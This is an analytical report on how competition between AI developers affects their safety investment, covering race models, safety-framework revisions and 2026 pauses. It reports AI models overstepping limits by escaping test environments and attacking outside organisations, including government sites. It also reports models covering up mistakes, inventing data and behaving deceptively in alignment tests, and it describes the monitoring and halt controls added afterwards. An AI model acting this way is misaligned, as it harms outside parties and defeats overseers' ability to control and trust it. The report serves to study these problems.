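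Armstrong and colleagues don't examine a leader that commits to more safety than its lead allows, but their payoffs can be used to work out what would happen. Suppose that the leader is again 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, and commits to complete safety. A single rival can then win with a safety level just below 0.8, which it prefers to the 0.5 it would get by conceding. The leader loses the race, but the winner's safety is nearly 0.8 instead of the 0.4 it would have been without the commitment. If there is a second rival level with the first, the two keep undercutting each other until they take no precautions, and the winner's safety falls from 0.4 to 0. Calvin's view that a company should slow down without waiting for others is therefore right when there is one rival, but two close rivals are enough to justify Amodei's reason for staying at the frontier.

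In Gan's model, a developer that cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three developers, but 18 percentage points is a lot for one company's decision. The calculation assumes that the developers are equally dangerous. If the one that slows down was already more careful than the others, it contributed less of the danger, so slowing down lowers the probability by less.

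When one developer in the model slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. Their chances of winning the prize improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but they may also gain more from going a little faster. With three developers, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline is exactly at that threshold, so a small change in an unmeasured input would determine whether they slow down or speed up.

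The claim that rivals follow a credible commitment is therefore too optimistic as a general rule. The effect of a commitment depends on how many close competitors there are, how much of the reward goes to the winner, and whether rivals can see a developer's restraint and expect it to last.

### Experiments with people and language models

Before researchers ran experiments, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) predicted when players would cut corners by simulating players who copy the most successful strategies. If the prize is close and skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the group when the probability that skipping them leads to disaster is above 1 − 1/1.5 = 33%. But the players settle on safe development only when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5) = 78%. Between 33% and 78%,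 they skip precautions even though all of them would do better by being careful. Below 33%, the group gains from going fast, so forcing everyone to be careful would leave the group worse off.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, matched in pairs, who each took the role of a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced the company by one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds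 in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The rules may partly explain this, because raising the maximum hardly reduced the incentive to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who does the same can expect 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize with little chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 units when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%.

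The more interesting results come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

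This fits conditional willingness, but the experiment can't show that competition causes carelessness, because every participant had a rival. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe in the economic models ruins everyone. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, without the shareholders or regulators that developers face.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Google models ranged from 73% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but it didn't reproduce the variety of human play. When the researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns,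 they found all 11 among the human players but only two in the races by Claude Opus 5.

A player must also keep track of the game, and a separate check found that a small open model from Alibaba often could not. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% about the current state of a race and 17% about expected payoffs. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano under its ordinary instructions chose Unsafe more often when it was behind. When the researchers described the company's executive as keen on risk, the leaders took more risks than the players behind them. Results like these are evidence about particular models and prompts. They don't show how the companies that built the models would behave in a race, so Claude's caution in the game is not evidence that Anthropic would be cautious.

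### Are safety and speed really rivals?

Most of these models assume that a developer has to give up speed to gain safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same assumption and cites the closure of safety teams at major AI developers as evidence that racing companies try to give up as little as possible for safety. But closures are ambiguous evidence, as OpenAI's reorganisations showed, and a company without close rivals might also close a safety team to save money.

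Some safety work, such as training on human ratings, also improves the product, and some buyers will pay for a model they can trust. Emery and colleagues cite an earlier race model in which safety and research progress are complements. Other measures, such as Anthropic's later filters, cost too little to affect a race and cause no delay once they work, so competition can hardly explain why a developer leaves such measures out.

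The race models fit best when safety measures take time, such as longer testing, a postponed release or a decision not to train a model. If a developer with close rivals postpones a release, it may lose the sales permanently, whereas a developer without close rivals would still receive much of the money later.

Nobody has estimated the models' parameters from the behaviour of real developers. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, and there is no agreed way to measure one company's enmity towards another or the share of future profits that goes to the winner. The models also tend to treat firms as identical, and identical firms all choose the same level of safety. Competition can help to explain why even the best developers fall short, but a race between identical firms can't explain why Anthropic does so much more than xAI. That gap must come from differences between the companies, such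 as their resources, their beliefs about the danger or how far they are behind the leader.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing to AGI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning in a payoff table and rejects it, arguing that people who favour racing may overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

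*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, states the objection precisely. If neither developer builds a superhuman AI, nothing changes. If only one builds it, that developer wins unless the AI escapes control, which is a catastrophe for both. If both build it, each has an even chance of getting there first. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −10 and a catastrophe −90. The table gives one developer's expected payoffs for two probabilities of catastrophe.

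| | Risk 5%, rival pauses | Risk 5%, rival builds | Risk 20%, rival pauses | Risk 20%, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Developer builds | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At a risk of 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Two developers who trust each other to pause then have no reason to break their agreement. The change comes where the gain from building alone is zero:

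probability of catastrophe = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

Here the threshold is 10 ÷ 100 = 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, although supporters of racing mention that fear most often.

In a stag hunt, an agreement mainly has to assure each developer that the others are pausing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it has to keep each developer from continuing even when the others are pausing. Schelling's hockey players who thought a helmet slowed them down were in a prisoner's dilemma.

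The essay's argument is weaker if developers can choose between many speeds. A company that breaks a pause by going slightly faster adds only a little danger but may gain a valuable lead. In Gan's model, each developer would gain by going faster than the pace set by the common rule, even though racing carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Players in the experiment's nine-round race faced the same temptation, because one Unsafe choice was enough to win. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also choose any speed, but they can resist the temptation in the middle range because each sees the other's progress and can respond. So the structure of the race depends on both how dangerous the technology is and how visible a small breach is.

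The effect of competition also depends on how likely each developer thinks a catastrophe is. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, have both put the probability at 10% or more, while Mistral's leaders tend to play down such risks. With the payoffs in the table, a developer that puts the risk at 5% will build whatever the others do. A competitor that puts it at 20% would pause if the first developer did too, but since the first won't, it also builds. Evidence about the danger could persuade the first developer to pause, even though a rival's promise to do so would not.

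## What have developers done when safety and speed conflicted?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Under developers' later promises, by contrast, a company may do less for safety if its competitors are careless.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

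Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. In the policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures its models required (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The commitment had an exception for competitors from the start. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 and gave up the commitment in February 2026.

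| Version | If Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards | What competitors can change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It pauses training or delays release | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
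| February 2026 | It publishes its assessment of the risk and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead | It delays highly capable models if it is clearly in the lead, or if every relevant competitor demonstrably has strong safety measures |
| April 2026 | The same, but it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | The same |

Keeping the promise would have required little sacrifice from Anthropic in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it had not yet had to choose between pausing and letting careless rivals overtake it. It also kept all its existing safeguards. Keeping the promise would have become much harder later, because the old policy would have required much stronger security for more capable models, which Anthropic doubted it could provide alone. In the new policy, Anthropic recommends such measures to the whole industry but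 says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help with the most difficult safeguards by the time its models needed them, but governments had moved slowly. Williams and Freund mention another reason, which is that the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could force Anthropic to pause.

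Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks the company should be held to account for breaking its word. Other critics compared the change with earlier assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

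Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a company knows too little in advance to choose binding commitments wisely. This is a good reason to avoid very specific rules, but it hardly explains why Anthropic dropped the general principle of not going ahead without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they preferred an honest statement of its intentions to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors.

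Mowshowitz objects more specifically that the 2024 exception applied only once another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, and only because Anthropic would then add little risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold first.

Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful, situations in which it can wait without fear of being overtaken. It has no duty to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety. Such a race could easily arise. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors and each has a 70% chance of being able to show that its safety measures are strong, the chance that all four can do so is only 0.7⁴, or 24%, assuming the chances are independent.

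The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Another promise isn't limited to these models. If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

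The policy fits conditional willingness better than unwillingness, because an unwilling company would have no reason to promise a delay when it was ahead. But the promise covers circumstances that may never occur. Anthropic added the sentence about pausing in other cases in April, after the criticism. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the addition among changes that are "mostly clarificatory". Saying that it would "strongly consider" an action leaves the company free not to take it.

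### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had made its safety requirements partly conditional on what competitors did. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* promised not to release a model with a "High" capability for severe harm until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it required such safeguards even during development. But if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements. It would announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

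This limit could still allow a large fall in safety. On the ten-point scale from the invented examples, if a rival released a dangerous model at 3, a developer at 8 could lower its safety to just above 3. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer would be enough to release all the others from their requirements. The clause might also discourage carelessness, since a careless developer would know that OpenAI could lower its own safety in response. But this would deter only a developer that takes the shared danger seriously and would otherwise have benefited from OpenAI's restraint.

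OpenAI gave up nothing by adopting the clause, and there is no public sign that the company has used it. The clause is evidence that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to its competitors, but not that competition had already made it less safe. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of how competition affected its safety.

### Shorter tests and ignored warnings

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. It also released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety document only weeks later.

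A lack of means probably doesn't explain the late documents, because both companies had written such reports before and a report costs little compared with the model. Competition more plausibly explains the shorter tests, since giving testers more time delays the release. But a developer that automates its tests can do the same amount of checking in less time, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. An outsider would have to know what the testers left out to judge whether it was.

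There is better evidence about a decision in 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Some months later, in July, its models broke out of their test environment and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

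OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the attack, supports part of the warning. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or use of a model with tools. For models above a certain level of capability, it then required monitoring of all training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and of all tests with tools.

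The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches, so a test that costs $1 million would need another $200,000 for monitoring. That is a noticeable expense, but OpenAI could pay it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass it on to customers. OpenAI was able to introduce the system within weeks of an attack, so it was probably not far beyond the company's means a few months earlier. Unwillingness to accept a delay is the explanation that best fits this case, particularly as the executives' reported answer was about the release date. They may also have thought the danger too remote to justify waiting, in which case better evidence might have changed their minds.

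The pattern seems to go back further. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Independent researchers also found flaws that let them read employees' internal messages and could have let them reach users' conversations. They told The New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

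*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every report seriously and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers found, but recognised that it had to improve faster. Joshua Saxe, of the AI security company Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was typical of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than about strengthening its systems. His explanation combines unwillingness to put security first with a kind of incompetence, because a company that grows fast can outgrow procedures that once worked.

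杨 also reports more than ten incidents in which OpenAI's systems tried to break into organisations without instructions to do so, including attempts on US government websites. The models also covered up mistakes and invented data. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed attacks by their own models on outside systems, so pressure at OpenAI alone can't explain the problem. But according to 杨, OpenAI had the most incidents that it internally classed as worrying, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and longtime critic of the company, blamed poor security and careless training.

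### When developers held back

Developers have also withheld models and stopped training, which sometimes set them back considerably. The table lists four decisions from 2026 and how long each took.

| Decision | What prompted it | Had the company's models already attacked outsiders? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview, April | Tests showing a leap in hacking ability | Not in any publicly known case | About two months until a similar model went on general sale |
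| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model might be critically dangerous | Yes | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI pauses training and tests of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Yes, in July | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Yes, in July | Several weeks until a later Astra model came out |

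Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks. Releasing it to everyone would have given attackers the same help before the software's owners had time to act. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

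If a general release of Mythos Preview had raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, a two-month delay would have cost about $540 million at the average sales of the first half of 2026, a third of its adjusted operating income. The true figure may be much lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power that year and might not have been able to serve a large new model to all its customers. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities, and Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that the company's warnings were partly bluster. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not determine how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

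This is the best example of a developer restraining itself before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's framework didn't promise this measure, and no rival was required to do the same. The case fits the race models, in which a developer with a good lead can take more precautions. If competitors were several months behind, Anthropic could wait two months and still be first.

OpenAI began its August pause right after the attack on Hugging Face, when it stopped using its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then gradually moved the work to more secure environments. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and postponed its largest planned training run while it looked for better evidence that the model would behave well. It had concluded on 7 August that an upcoming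 model, Astra, might have a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI had promised in 2025 to have safeguards in place while developing such a model, so the pause was consistent with its framework. The company described the "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It also adopted a stricter procedure for alarms. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. They then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the training run or test.

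A month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the August measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and tests of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The August measures had evidently left a gap, which suggests that OpenAI's willingness to invest in safety wasn't enough by itself.

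OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, during the September pause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI acted on test results before customers could be harmed, though it had become much more cautious since July. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

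Fixing a deceptive model may also have been good business, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The delay may have been a sacrifice, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it had another way to raise money.

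### How much a pause reveals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers agreed in late July that no company could risk slowing down alone. Within three weeks, OpenAI announced a pause that its main rival, Anthropic, declined to join. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it need not pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. A leading developer can therefore stop some of its work, at least for a few weeks, without a common rule and still regain a leading position.

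OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and other work continued during the first. In the baseline of Gan's race model, the common rule would extend the race by 51 months, about 60 times as long. A company's willingness to lose a month is weak evidence that it would give up several years of progress, particularly if its competitors used that time to overtake it.

A pause can reveal more about a company's motives when it comes before an incident than after one. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be truly cautious or only protective of its reputation. After a public disaster, the first kind might pause 90% of the time and the second kind 75%, so a pause should raise their estimate that the company is truly cautious only from 50% to 55%. If nothing has gone wrong, the figures might be 40% and 5%, and a pause should raise the estimate to 89%. That would make the decision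 to hold back Mythos Preview much stronger evidence of caution than OpenAI's August pause. But if publicity and a shortage of computing power would lead the second kind of company to hold back such a model 20% of the time, the estimate rises only to 67%.

OpenAI's pause has several plausible motives. Altman said the company had always intended to act if its models' capabilities outran its work on safety. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort but said more researchers would have left without it. OpenAI had recently lost several senior people who worked on safety or ethics, including its head of safety systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares. A company might want to reassure its staff, future investors and the government while also fearing another attack by its own models.

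Outsiders see only a small part of what developers decide. The employees' warnings at OpenAI became public because someone showed the emails to a newspaper, months after the executives had answered them. When executives heed a warning, there is usually no story to leak, so published accounts may make companies look worse than they are. Companies are also more likely to announce a pause than a decision to skip one, which makes them look better. The cases come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three best performers in the safety index, and none involves Mistral, DeepSeek or xAI. They are therefore more useful for explaining why the leaders fall short of what the risk requires than why the others trail them.

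### Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do

Anthropic has said more explicitly than any other developer that its willingness to invest in safety is conditional. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on risks from AI that acts on its own. He concluded, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, that "the only solution is legislation". He then saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, even if every company in the democracies did.

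By June the company was discussing how an international pause might work. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier development. They expected Anthropic to "slow down or temporarily pause" its own work, provided that the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what triggers a pause and what ends it. Each company would also need to verify that the others had stopped, because anyone who cheated could take the lead, but a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

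Favaro and Clark think that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a common rule, because it would mainly change which company was ahead. In Gan's model, though, achieving much less than a common rule can still mean a large reduction in risk.

The timing made some observers suspicious. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and an analysis from Fudan University looked for commercial considerations behind the call. Such a pause would protect the position of the companies that were ahead when it began, and Anthropic was among them. But a company about to sell shares would normally avoid telling investors that it might stop developing its product.

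Support for the idea grew over the summer. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, Fortune reported. They also argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, a point The Decoder highlights. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, in a message that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

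In September Amodei went further and called on AI companies themselves to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that a few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Later that month Amodei signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House and described it as only "a start".

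Basu, citing Reuters, reports that in a leaked version of its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The company was thus prepared to repeat its view of the danger in a document meant to sell its shares. But the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic would slow down, because companies disclose risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

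Anthropic has acted as one would expect of a conditionally willing developer, which supports a common rule but doesn't act until the rule is in place. A company that wants to be seen as responsible and expects never to have to pay for it would act the same way. Suppose that a three-month pause would cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue for those months, or about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter rate, and that the chance of a verified international agreement is 2%. Promising to pause under such an agreement would then have an expected cost of about $33 million. Spending money to make the agreement more likely is better evidence of willingness. Amodei announced in June that Anthropic would release a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for lost jobs, and that it intended to back them with substantial funding.

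Anthropic's offer to match a slowdown was partly tested in August, when OpenAI, a close rival, slowed down and Anthropic did not follow. This doesn't refute the offer, because OpenAI's pause covered only some of its work, no outsider had verified it, and it was a response to problems with OpenAI's own models and security. But it shows how narrow Anthropic's condition is. Developer C in the invented example matches whatever its rivals do, whereas Anthropic has offered to match a slowdown only if all the other developers near the frontier take part.

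Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards is easier to test because it requires neither an international agreement nor a pause. OpenAI has now published what its expanded monitoring covers and roughly what it costs, and Anthropic admitted in August that it had failed to monitor some agents with access to sensitive resources. If OpenAI's system proves clearly better, Anthropic should make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic has promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, and these should show whether it has made that effort.

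## When is safety profitable for a developer?

A developer can make money from safety when its customers would lose money if the model misbehaved. A travel agency whose chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking may lose business or pay a penalty, so it has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. Safety is part of the product this customer is buying, whereas the race models represent it mainly as a sacrifice.

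### How a customer's losses become a developer's revenue

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how strong this incentive is. In its setup, one provider sells access to its language model to several competing businesses. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, which more safety training makes rarer. The provider first decides how much of this training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. Each business can add safety training with its own data before it competes for consumers. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, so it gains from safety only because a business that expects to lose less from accidents will agree to a higher fee.

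Suppose that ten travel agencies sell fairly similar holidays, and that an agency whose chatbot has learned from x thousand safety examples loses $4 million ÷ x in profit through accidents. Each thousand examples costs $10,000. The agency wants to minimise

$4 million ÷ x + $10,000 × x

The total is lowest at x = 20, where accidents and training cost $200,000 each. An agency with lower costs also wins customers from its competitors. If the holidays score 0.5 on a scale of similarity from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that three quarters of an agency's gain from safety comes at the other agencies' expense. Agencies that maximised their joint profit would ignore that part, count only the remaining quarter ($1 million ÷ x), and stop at 10,000 examples each, half as many as when they compete.

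Adding competitors can still make each chatbot less safe. The table applies the same formulas to a market of fixed size.

| Number of agencies | Examples each agency chooses | Examples that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

A travel agency with one competitor sells more holidays than an agency with nine, so it saves more money when it lowers the accident cost of each sale.

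The provider, meanwhile, may do too little training. Its training helps all ten agencies at once, though general examples suit each agency less well than its own data. Suppose that 6,250 of the provider's examples are worth 2,500 of an agency's own, and 25,000 are worth 5,000. Increasing the provider's examples from 6,250 to 25,000 would cost it $187,500. Each agency would save $25,000 on its own training, or $250,000 for all ten, leaving the provider and agencies $62,500 better off overall. But if the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the provider recovers only half the saving, $125,000, through its fees. It would lose $62,500, so it stops at 6,250 examples. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, so their chatbots are just as safe but the total cost is higher.

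Competition between providers would lower the fee but should hardly change how much safety training they do, because a further improvement saves a customer the same amount whatever the fee. The race models lead to a more pessimistic conclusion because precautions in them take time.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training doesn't make a model less useful. Tsoy also assumes that businesses know how often accidents will happen, though real customers usually don't.

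### Do buyers pay for safety?

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and presents itself as the careful developer. The data firm PitchBook (2026) put businesses' share of its revenue at 80%. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. Anthropic reports in its share offering material that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier.

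Those customers may have chosen Anthropic for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on businesses. PitchBook rated the durability of Anthropic's competitive advantage 9.0 out of 10 and pointed to a programming test on which Claude scored 69.2% and OpenAI's best model 58.6%. Anthropic's sales could be the same even if buyers cared only about code quality.

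The third quarter of 2026 offers a slightly better test. If buyers strongly preferred a safe supplier, Anthropic should have gained customers at OpenAI's expense after OpenAI's models attacked other organisations in July. Instead, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and that its revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months. He attributes this mainly to a period when its models performed less well in practice. The test is heavily confounded because Anthropic was also short of computing power and had to disclose attacks by its own models, and 45% growth in a quarter is still strong. But these figures show no sign that safety mattered more to buyers than quality.

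Buyers also care about price. Axios reports that some companies are reconsidering their spending on AI and looking into cheaper models. A customer that leaves for a cheaper model isn't willing to pay much extra for a safer one.

A company can even lose business because of its reputation for caution. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic also warned that the government's attitude might damage its relations with customers. However, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) notes that companies routinely include such warnings.

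Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would be odd if Anthropic expected investors to pay more for a company that made such sacrifices. But lawyers may have influenced the wording, since Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

### The race to the top

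Amodei's case for staying at the frontier relies on a race to the top. If a careful developer attracts customers and staff, its rivals have to copy its practices to keep up, so competition raises safety instead of lowering it.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that developers follow each other's safety practices. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic also finds that the voluntary schemes it has joined overlap considerably in their core requirements. But governments wanted frameworks too, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. Some developers may therefore have been responding to governments rather than to Anthropic.

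Mistral sells to businesses but has no framework, which would be surprising if customers were driving the imitation. The weaker developers also haven't caught up with the leading three in the AI Safety Index.

Companies can copy exceptions to safety commitments as easily as the commitments themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic gave itself room to lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, and OpenAI adopted a clause with a similar purpose six months later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it took the idea from Anthropic, but it is also unclear whether companies copied their safety frameworks from each other. The race to the top has at best a mixed record, because it seems to have spread these frameworks, which are cheap and public, but there is much less evidence that it has spread expensive precautions.

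### Harms that the price leaves out

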